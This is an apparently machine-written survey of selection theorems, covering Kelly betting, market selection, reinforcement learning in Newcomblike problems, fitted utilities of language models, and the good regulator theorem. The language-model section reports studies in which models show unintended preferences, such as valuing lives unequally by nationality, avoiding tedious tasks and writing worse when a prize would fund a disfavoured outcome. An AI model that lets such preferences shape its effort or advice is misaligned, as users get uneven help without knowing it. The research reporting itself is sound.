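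*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derived the rule for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire, and showed that the gambler's best growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. Kelly contrasted the rule with maximising expected wealth, which would mean staking everything on every bet. With the 60% coin, ten such bets multiply expected wealth by about 6.2, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing and a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times the starting sum.

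Suppose many bettors with different stakes play for a long time. After 100 bets with 60 wins, someone who stakes 20% of their money on each bet has over 200 times as much as someone who began with the same sum and stakes 50%. The gap keeps widening, and nearly all the money ends up with those whose stakes maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Kelly stressed that the result does not depend on how the gambler values money. The logarithm comes in because repeated bets multiply wealth, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Whatever the bettors want, nearly all the money ends up with people who act as if they valued it logarithmically.

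People don't naturally follow Kelly's rule when they bet. Ben Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads. About 95% of them should have reached the $250 cap on winnings if they had followed Kelly's rule, but only 21% did, and 28% went bust. The theorem predicts which bettors end up with the money, regardless of what they intended.

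The argument needs several premises. One is that bettors reinvest their winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should maximise expected value. Another premise is a long series of independent bets, because the argument relies on the law of large numbers. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a known number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler feels about being broke or rich. The bettors must also bear their own losses, because a backer who replaced every loss could keep a reckless bettor in the game forever. Finally, Kelly compared his rule only with other fixed rules, not with stakes that change over time.

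The size of the population matters too. Take 1,000 bettors who stake everything on each bet and 1,000 who stake 20%, each with a separate coin and the same starting sum. After ten bets, about six of those who stake everything still have money, and together they hold roughly four times as much as the entire 20% group. After thirty bets, the chance that even one of them has money left is about 1 in 4,500. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley made a similar point in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), in response to a claim that overconfident traders can thrive as a group although each of them is likely to do badly. They showed that the claim depends on letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, the overconfident group's share of wealth eventually vanishes.

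### Selection among traders

Kelly's bookmaker offers the same odds however much anyone bets, but market prices depend on what traders do, so one trader's success changes the terms for the others. Economists had long appealed to selection in markets without modelling it. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which fail to maximise profits lose resources and survive only with outside help, so economists may as well assume that firms maximise profits. Armen Alchian had been more careful three years earlier. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

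In a small example market, traders can buy tickets each round that pay a dollar if the 60% coin lands heads, and tickets that pay a dollar if it lands tails. Ruth correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, and Carl believes it is 50%. They start with equal wealth, and each divides all of it between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to those beliefs. The price of a heads ticket is then the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 55 cents. If the coin lands heads, Ruth's wealth grows to 0.6/0.55 times what it was, and Carl's shrinks to 0.5/0.55 times what it was.

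The ticket price cancels out of the ratio of Ruth's wealth to Carl's. Heads multiplies that ratio by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. A bettor who stakes 20% at even odds has his wealth multiplied by the same factors, so Ruth's lead grows at the same rate, 0.020 per round. Her share of the wealth approaches 100%, and the price of a heads ticket approaches 60 cents.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the general formula. If state $s$ occurs with probability $q_s$ and a trader always puts a fraction $\alpha_s$ of her wealth on it, her distance from the truth is the relative entropy

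$$I_q(\alpha) = \sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{\alpha_s}$$

and the trader with the smallest distance ends up with everything. Ruth's distance is zero and Carl's is 0.020. A trader who believed 80% would have a distance of 0.105. If Ruth stayed away, Carl would drive that trader out, and the price would settle at 50 cents, which is wrong. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, point out that the wealth shares change exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of the traders' rival theories. The price is therefore the forecast of a Bayesian who began with those theories and no others.

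In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that if all traders save at the same rate, the investment rule that wins is to maximise expected log wealth using accurate beliefs. A trader with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk can lose to one whose mistaken beliefs happen to bring her closer to that rule, so the market does not select for rationality as such. Similarly, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually, because they pay out money that would have carried them through a run of losses.

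Alvaro Sandroni (2000) let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and found that among equally patient traders, the survivors all have accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy in which trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. This includes economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event. Attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives, because each trader gives up wealth in futures she considers nearly impossible in return for more in the futures she expects. As a result, only traders with accurate beliefs still have wealth in the future that actually happens.

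Patience does matter. For the simplest case, where chances are the same in every round and total resources are bounded, Blume and Easley define a survival index

$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - I_q(\rho_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight trader $i$ puts on the next period relative to the present one and $\rho_i$ is her beliefs. Anyone whose index falls short of the highest vanishes. If Carl's $\beta$ is 0.98 and Ruth's is 0.95, his index is about −0.040 and hers is −0.051. Carl ends up with the wealth despite his mistake, and the price goes to 50 cents.

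Accurate traders can also lose in incomplete markets, where the bets they need may be unavailable. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders save by buying the same asset. One knows that it will double their money, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The first trader cannot bet against the second. The optimist saves more because she expects a higher return, and the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 2% in ten periods. This example is contrived, but Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proved that in a large class of incomplete markets a trader can survive with beliefs that never converge to the truth. They also constructed cases in which a trader with wrong beliefs survives and influences prices despite being less patient than an accurate rival. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market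 Selection*, found that even the favourable result does not extend much beyond economies with bounded resources or bounded relative aversion to risk.

Modeling a different selection process can also change the answer. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory under which types with above-average payoffs become more common. In this model, whether less rational traders persist depends on how the types affect one another and on differences in the frictions they face. Blume and Easley had criticized this approach in 2008, suspecting that economists choose the replicator equation because game theorists traditionally use it. They thought a model of imitation should follow how people in the market actually learn from each other.

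Real traders revise their beliefs, and selection among traders who learn is severe. Easley and colleagues define a trader's cumulative regret as the log wealth she would have gained by using the best fixed rule in hindsight, minus the log wealth she did gain. The change in the log of two traders' wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets, so a trader survives only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant. Suppose her regret exceeds a rival's by $\ln T$ after $T$ rounds. After a million rounds, the excess averages only about 0.00001 per round, which most computer scientists would count as successful learning, but her wealth relative to the rival's has fallen by a factor of a million.

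A Bayesian who starts with a finite list of theories that includes the true one drives out these slower learners. If the true theory is missing from the list, or the Bayesian makes tiny random errors in updating, the slower learners drive out the Bayesian.

### Reinforcement learning when rewards depend on the policy

When a single agent learns by trial and error, learning favours some policies over others, even though no agent goes bankrupt. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves results about which policies are favoured. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Linsefors suggested the paper as a selection theorem, and Wentworth agreed.

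The paper is about value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. In a standard environment, suitable versions of this method learn an optimal policy. Bell and colleagues consider environments where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their example, a self-driving car that picks its driving style at random each morning has fewer accidents on its careful days. But if the cars always drive carefully and other drivers know it, those drivers start cutting them off.

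Newcomb's problem is the classic case. An agent may take a closed box alone, or the closed box and an open one with a small prize inside. A predictor has filled the closed box with a larger prize if it expected the agent to leave the open box behind. In the paper's version the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which action it will draw from them. Let the prizes be worth 10 and 5, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box, which is also the probability that the box is full. Taking one box then brings $10p$ on average and taking both brings $10p + 5$. The policy as a whole earns

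$$p\cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p$$

which is highest, at 10, when the agent always takes one box.

A value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot keep taking only the closed box. Whenever it tries both boxes, it gets 15 instead of 10, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty more often. This makes both actions less rewarding, but taking both boxes always earns 5 more than taking one. If the learner settles, it settles on taking both boxes, for a reward of 5.

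Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses is a best action for an agent following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it almost always ends up taking the action that looks best, any policy it converges to is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck taking one box, because it may never find out what taking both would bring.

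Some learners never converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the agent's probabilities, chooses a city with the same probabilities. The agent earns 10 if it survives by choosing a different city from Death. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which gives the agent an even chance of surviving. But a common type of learner, called epsilon-greedy, nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value, so it cannot choose the two cities with equal probability. It goes to one city until that city's estimate drops, switches to the other, and later switches back. Even if it spends half its time in each city, it earns almost nothing, because Death always knows where it will probably go.

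Softmax learners turn their estimates into probabilities, so they can mix actions. In simulations of a lopsided version of the problem, they reliably found the ratifiable policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which learning pushes the policy away from the only ratifiable one whenever it comes close. They proved that, with probability 1, softmax learners never converge in this problem. They suspect, but have not proved, that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. Their simulated learners kept cycling in that game.

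These results cover only learners that estimate the value of actions without modelling the environment. Bell and colleagues left methods that adjust the policy directly to later work, but noted that learners that assign values to whole policies generally find the best policy available to them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies that idea to simple Newcomb-like problems. Its agent evaluates policies more directly and plans for the worst case among the environments it considers possible.

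### What each process selects

| Process | What carries over | What varies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated betting | Each bettor's wealth | The fraction staked | Growth of log wealth at fixed odds |
| Asset market | Each trader's wealth, and so her weight in the price | Beliefs, patience and investment rules | Keeping pace with every rival |
| Value-based learning | One agent's reward estimates | The actions it tries | An action's reward under the current policy |

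In both the betting model and the basic market model, a rule gains influence because its owner gets richer, not because the rule is copied in the biological sense. Blume and Easley warn that the comparison with evolution breaks down when one looks for anything like genes. Neither model introduces new rules, so if no bettor stakes 20%, the money goes to the bettor whose stake makes wealth grow fastest.

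Value-based learning has no population, and this can reverse the outcome. Suppose agents with fixed policies played Newcomb's problem and left copies in proportion to their rewards. One-boxers would earn 10 per round and two-boxers would earn 5. Starting from equal numbers, one-boxers would outnumber two-boxers by about a thousand to one after ten rounds. A value-based learner facing the same boxes and predictor learns to take both, because it compares single actions, whereas the number of copies an agent leaves depends on what its whole policy earns.

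## Measured preferences of language models

If selection for performance produces coherent agents, a capable system's choices should fit a utility function. Researchers can test this on large language models by giving them thousands of choices in plain English. Developers first train these models to predict text, most of it written by people, and then adjust them in post-training to follow instructions and give answers people rate highly.

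Early tests checked whether models know the theory of rational choice. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divided economic rationality into 64 elements, each with right answers, and tested 14 models with 134,750 questions. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably do better than guessing. But a model can answer questions about transitivity correctly and still have circular preferences, so its score is weak evidence about its own preferences.

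### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and presented them in pairs. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

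They turned the answers into utilities with a random-utility model, which assumes that an outcome's utility wobbles around a fixed average from one answer to the next. If the wobble follows a bell curve, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{s}\right), \qquad s=\sqrt{v_x+v_y}$$

Here $m$ is an outcome's average utility, $v$ is the variance of that utility, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

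Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 69% of the time and a piano over the horse 84% of the time. If every variance is 1/2, then $s$ equals 1, and utilities of 0 for the kayak, 0.5 for the horse and 1.5 for the piano fit these figures. These utilities predict that the model will choose the piano over the kayak 93% of the time, a comparison that wasn't used in the fit. If the model instead chooses the kayak over the piano 70% of the time, its majority choices form a cycle, and any three utilities will fail to predict the majority choice for at least one pair.

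The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fit uses only 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. It can therefore fail to match the measured preferences, unlike Shah's utility function, which is as long as the behaviour it describes and could never fail.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also answered more decisively, which they treat as a sign of completeness. But the two measures overlap, so a model may show fewer cycles simply because it answers more decisively. Even in the consistent version of the piano example, drawing one answer per pair gives a cycle about 9% of the time.

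The researchers also tested lotteries. An even chance of the piano or the kayak should have a utility of 0.75, which puts it above the horse. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. This is more than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from choices among lotteries, while the fitted utilities come from how often a model's choices vary, and an agent whose choices never varied would reveal only a ranking.

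Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Developers probably did not intend some of the measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the 2026 work, reports that the newer models rate people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than Western Europeans.

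### Neutral answers and option order

A forced-choice question has no option for "no preference". In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern more widely in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. Dropping the neutral answers made the remaining ranking a much better predictor of forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So some stated preferences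 carry over to new cases, but forced choice mixes them with many answers that reflect a weak preference or none.

A neutral answer is hard to interpret. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal whenever it can. Or GPT-4o may have no preference but lean slightly one way when forced to choose, which produces a ranking over many comparisons. A neutral answer also doesn't show whether the preferences are complete, since it is consistent with both indifference and a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues give an example that comes close to the test of slightly improving one option. Offered \$3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. With \$10,000 it always took the money, and with \$1,000 it always took the car. But a preferential gap could easily remain after adding one dollar and disappear at \$10,000, so the example is also consistent with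 both indifference and a gap.

They regard "always pick A" as how the model expresses indifference when the format doesn't allow it to do so directly. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead count cycles caused by a bias towards one position as incoherent, like any other cycle. Wang and colleagues have the better case where the coherence argument is concerned, because a trader can choose the order of the options. Suppose GPT-4o holds \$3,000 and the trader lists a car as option A. GPT-4o gives up the money for the car. The trader then lists \$2,900 as option A, and if GPT-4o still regards the two as close, it takes the money and ends up \$100 poorer. The model remains open to such trades even if researchers average over both orders when they measure its preferences.

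Some other changes of format matter too. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. By contrast, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which inferred preferences from travel choices, found that different prompts could shift them a great deal. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how their agreement with various statements changed. Listing the answers in reverse order usually reversed the direction of the change.

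### Small improvements

In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar designed a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and rewrote each in seven versions, from least to most attractive. Models compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the less attractive one before it. If the win rate drops between any version and the next, the model fails on that comparison.

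Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Seven different win rates in random order would pass about once in 5,000 tries, so the models are far from random, but a coherent agent would pass nearly every time. The models picked the better of two versions 97% of the time when they saw them side by side, so they understood the versions. A model might therefore have cyclic preferences, choosing version five over version four, version four over some third outcome, and that outcome over version five.

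Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence increases with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning before answering raised all three pass rates by 17 to 33 percentage points. However, a flat curve passes this test, so a model that rejects all seven versions every time scores 100%. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, had notably flat curves. The ranking of models by pass rate is therefore less informative than the finding that they all fail often.

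A single utility function may also be the wrong thing to fit to a language model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict pairwise choices, in areas such as jokes and moral dilemmas, better than one ranking does. This result resembles the committees in Wentworth's account of subagents, though it would also take several rankings to predict a model that answered in different characters on different occasions.

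### From answers to actions

The coherence argument is about what agents do, but most of these experiments record only what models say. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' stated principles with their choices in situations described to them, such as controlling a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that those choices were still hypothetical. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out whichever task they picked.

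With questions taken from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation weakened to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards one position. With occupational tasks, the correlation was −0.25 after the same exclusion, which could easily be due to chance. So the link between capability and coherence partly holds when choices have consequences, and some of it comes from weak models that favour whichever option is in a certain position.

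Medical decisions allow a closer test of expected utility, because they involve probabilities. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the only options are to diagnose the illness or not, one should diagnose it whenever its probability exceeds 20%. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability and the decision separately, then worked out which weighting of the errors would best explain the decisions. It found substantial but imperfect consistency. The models were poor at describing the trade-offs that their decisions implied.

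Preferences also predict some kinds of behaviour but not others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. The rankings correlated at 0.94 or higher with the advice the models gave users about where to donate, and models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. When the models were told that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient, two did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no effect. On complex agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

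Zhou and Ackerman offered models a direct incentive by asking them to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and saying that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since judges preferred the entry written after a simple instruction to make an effort 76.8% of the time. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but the quality of their writing fell when the prize would fund something harmful, so the stated consequences did have some effect.

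A good utility fit therefore supports the as-if conclusion that an observer can predict which outcome a model will pick from a pair, and often what it will recommend, by supposing that it maximises a utility function. Extending this conclusion to how hard the model works requires separate evidence, which so far is mostly negative. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that predict the fitted utilities from a network's internal activity, but this supports only an information conclusion, namely that the activity contains information about those utilities.

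### Imitation or selection

A good fit need not result from selection against losses. People write most of the text that models learn from, and their preferences are fairly coherent. For example, almost everyone prefers saving more lives to saving fewer, and a model that had learned only to answer as people do would share that preference even if it had never been selected against losses.

Several findings favour this explanation. When Mazeika and colleagues began their prompts with a line such as "You are Joe Biden", a single Llama model produced a separate set of utilities for each politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The model's parameters did not change, so these preferences belong to the character it was playing. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing Life Preferences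 Through LLMs* that GPT-5.4's choices between pairs of life stories help predict the choices Americans make. In the tests by Ajayi and colleagues, models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, and most consistent about life and species.

However, imitating a crowd can produce incoherent preferences. Suppose a third of writers rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Every writer is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that reproduced these proportions would have circular preferences. Imitation produces coherent preferences only if people largely agree or if the model adopts one consistent character, which post-training may encourage.

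Wang and colleagues argue that many preferences have no obvious source in training. The models they tested avoided tedious tasks, for example, although developers reward models for doing such work. But people also dislike tedium and often write about it, so imitation could also explain the avoidance. The researchers acknowledge that they had no base models (models before post-training) to compare with.

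Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model, GLM-4.5. It passed 10% of the time, against 80% for the post-trained version without reasoning. The two scores are not comparable, so the gap doesn't show that post-training creates coherence. The researchers scored the base model by the exact probability it gave each answer, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. They scored the post-trained version by counting its answers, which were nearly all one way or the other, and the counts often tied. On a measure that allows small dips, the base model did better than average. Scoring both versions the same way would be an easy improvement.

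A stronger experiment would use goods that nobody has written about. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models about two invented currencies of equal value and how people chose between them, then had the models choose. One could extend this test to selection by training a base model on stories about two families of made-up tokens, in which collectors have circular preferences within each family, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that imitates the collectors should then choose in circles too.

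One copy of the model would next go through chains of trades with the first family of tokens. It would see only its current token and the latest offer, and would earn a fixed cash price for the token it held at the end. A second copy would make the same kind of trades for payments unrelated to its choices. The first copy would presumably learn the prices and stop trading those tokens in circles, so the informative test would use the second family, which neither copy has traded. If training against trading losses makes a model coherent in general, the first copy should choose in circles less often than the second on these new tokens. If coherence comes from the text, both copies should continue to choose in circles, as the collectors do.

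## The good regulator theorem and its repairs

An agent with consistent preferences can still be wrong about what its actions will lead to, so to act well it also seems to need a model of its surroundings. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), announced a proof of this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They argued that anyone who controls a system well must be modelling it, whether or not they set out to. They thought the result would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain that keeps its owner alive would have to learn by forming models of its environment. Researchers still cite the theorem for the claim in its title, although the proof establishes much less. For example, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites it to support the view that a decision-maker needs a good model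 of the environment it manipulates.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the proof, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

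It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. Left alone, a house is at 10° on cold days and 20° on mild ones. A controller that detects the weather can warm the house by 10°, cool it by 10° or do nothing. If it heats on cold days and does nothing on mild ones, the house is always at 20° and the entropy of its temperature is zero. If it instead heats with probability 1/2 on cold days, the house is at 20° on 75% of days and at 10° on the rest, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Moving probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so an optimal controller never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state.

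The controller can still mix actions that lead to the same outcome. If the house has two identical heaters, it could toss a coin each cold morning to choose between them without affecting the temperature. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, the action is a deterministic function of the state, so the same weather always gets the same response. This is the whole theorem, and by "model" they mean only that such a function exists. They acknowledged that other regulators can be just as successful without being models in this sense, which contradicts the word "every" in their title.

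Very simple devices qualify as models under this definition. If the house were so well insulated that it stayed at 20° in all weather, a heater switch stuck off would be a model of the weather, because "always off" is a deterministic function. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, because a controller that keeps the house at 10° all year, by cooling it on mild days and doing nothing on cold ones, scores as well as one that keeps it at 20°.

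An ordinary thermostat does not fit the proof, which assumes that the regulator can pick a separate action for each state of the system. A thermostat cannot do this because it senses only the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not the weather. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of control inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. For example, a cow's brain responds to a drop in blood temperature, but nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier and let the cow warm itself before its blood cools.

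John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote in 2016 that he got stuck reading the paper because it used basic notation in unusual ways and did not clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. He ended up working out his own version of what he guessed the theorem should be. Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He wrote that the claim is false if making a model means what it usually does, reconstructing a system's variables or structure from partial information. The regulator in the proof receives the full state as input, so it has nothing to reconstruct. It could copy its input to its output and still count as a model of a very complicated system.

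The theorem supports only a weak as-if conclusion, because it rules out only randomness that is harmful or pointless. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define world models, credits the theorem with inspiring many researchers but finds it of little direct use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Acting on incomplete information

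Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator some data $X$ instead of the state itself. If the data determine the state exactly, the original proof still works and its conclusion becomes slightly more interesting. For example, if a controller infers the weather from dozens of instrument readings, the theorem implies that it responds the same way to any two sets of readings that indicate the same weather.

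Usually the data leave the state uncertain, and the regulator can learn at most a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each state given the data. For this case Wentworth replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. Two sets of data that give the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so the same actions are best after both. The action of an optimal regulator without unnecessary variation is therefore a function of the posterior, and the regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior, discarded the data and then decided.

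Wentworth was not sure that this also held for entropy. Suppose there are only two readings, both equally common, and one always leads to a temperature of 20° while the other always leads to 10°. The temperature is certain once the reading is known, but its overall entropy is one bit. The best response to one reading can therefore depend on how the regulator responds to other readings.

Alfred Harwood settled the question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). Suppose that after some reading a regulator takes one action with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$, and keep the rest of its policy fixed. Let $P_1$ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always takes the first action after that reading, and $P_2$ the distribution if it always takes the second. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the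 average entropy of its parts:

$$H\big(qP_1 + (1-q)P_2\big) \ge qH(P_1) + (1-q)H(P_2)$$

If $P_1$ and $P_2$ differ, the mixture has strictly higher entropy than at least one of them, so the regulator would do better to commit to one action. Similar reasoning shows that a regulator gains nothing by responding differently to two readings with the same posterior. The proof allows both the outcome and the readings to involve chance. It also drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that only one distribution of outcomes has the lowest entropy.

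Harwood cautions that his theorem, the original theorem and Wentworth's version for incomplete information are all about behaviour and do not determine a regulator's internal structure. They therefore show only that a good regulator behaves as if it had a model of the system.

A commenter under Harwood's post objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything, and asked for a practical example that the theorem covers. Harwood replied that it was a toy model, and that he had studied entropy because reducing it is often necessary for reaching a goal. For example, a thermostat could average 25° by letting the room range evenly from −25° to 75°, but a better one keeps it close to 25°.

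### Storing data before the task is known

In Wentworth's final version, which others have called the "gooder regulator" theorem, the regulator has a memory. It receives the data $X$ and stores a summary $M$ before it receives a second input, $Y$, which determines its task. It then has to act on $M$ and $Y$ alone.

Suppose a heating system has broken down because of a fault in either the boiler or the pump, with equal probability. A repair robot runs a diagnostic test twice, and each run independently names the faulty part with probability 3/4. Later the robot learns the price of a boiler part. The part is worth 1 if the boiler is at fault and nothing otherwise, so the robot should order it if the probability of a boiler fault is higher than the price.

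| Test results | Frequency | Probability of a boiler fault | At a price of 0.3 | At a price of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler, boiler | 5/16 | 0.9 | Order | Order |
| Boiler, pump | 3/16 | 0.5 | Order | Decline |
| Pump, boiler | 3/16 | 0.5 | Order | Decline |
| Pump, pump | 5/16 | 0.1 | Decline | Decline |

The 0.9 in the first row comes from Bayes' rule. Two results naming the boiler have a probability of 9/16 if the boiler is at fault and 1/16 if the pump is, so a boiler fault is nine times as likely as a pump fault.

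If the price is always 0.3, the robot only has to remember whether to order, which takes 0.90 bits on average. If the price could also be 0.7, the robot needs three memory values, because the last two columns of the table contain three different patterns of response. The smallest adequate memory has one value for each posterior (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1) and takes 1.58 bits. It leaves out which test result came first, because that never affects a decision. Storing both results in sequence would take 1.95 bits.

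The general proof has the same two halves. First, if two sets of data give different posteriors, and some possible task has a different best action for each, the memory must differ too. Otherwise the regulator would act identically in both cases and be wrong in one. Second, if two sets of data give the same posterior, every task has the same best action for both, so a memory that separates them is larger than necessary. The smallest memory that allows optimal decisions therefore takes different values exactly when the posteriors differ, which means that the memory and the posterior determine each other.

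The first half depends on the variety of tasks. Wentworth requires that for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action for each. Prices of 0.6 and 0.7 would not meet this condition in the repair example, because the robot would decline at either price whether the probability was 0.5 or 0.1. Ten tests would give 1,024 possible sequences of results but only eleven posteriors. Forcing the memory to keep all eleven apart would take at least ten prices, one in each gap between neighbouring posteriors.

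*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that such results follow easily from standard statistics, where a "sufficient statistic" is a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to a given question. The post adds that a model of a given utility is enough to maximise it. This explains why an agent trained on one task may not need a model of its environment, like the robot when the price never changes. Wentworth replied that he agreed fully about the original theorem and at least partly about his own.

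His result also relies on assumptions about storage, and they do different jobs:

- The regulator cannot go back to the data once it knows the task. If it could, it would need no summary, and could work out only what the task at hand required.
- The memory is as small as possible. A robot with room to spare could store both test results in order. An observer could still work out the posterior from this larger memory, but the memory would no longer be equivalent to it.
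- The data matter only through the state of the system. If a customer might later ask which result came first, the robot would have to remember that as well.

The theorem also requires decisions to be exactly optimal. Suppose the price is 0.7 only one time in a hundred. A robot with a two-valued memory, which is enough for a price of 0.3, could decline whenever the price was 0.7 and lose only about a quarter of 1% of the best possible gain. A slightly imperfect robot can therefore lack a distinction that the theorem requires of a perfect one. Nayebi's results, which belong with the theorems on memory, address this by assuming only low regret.

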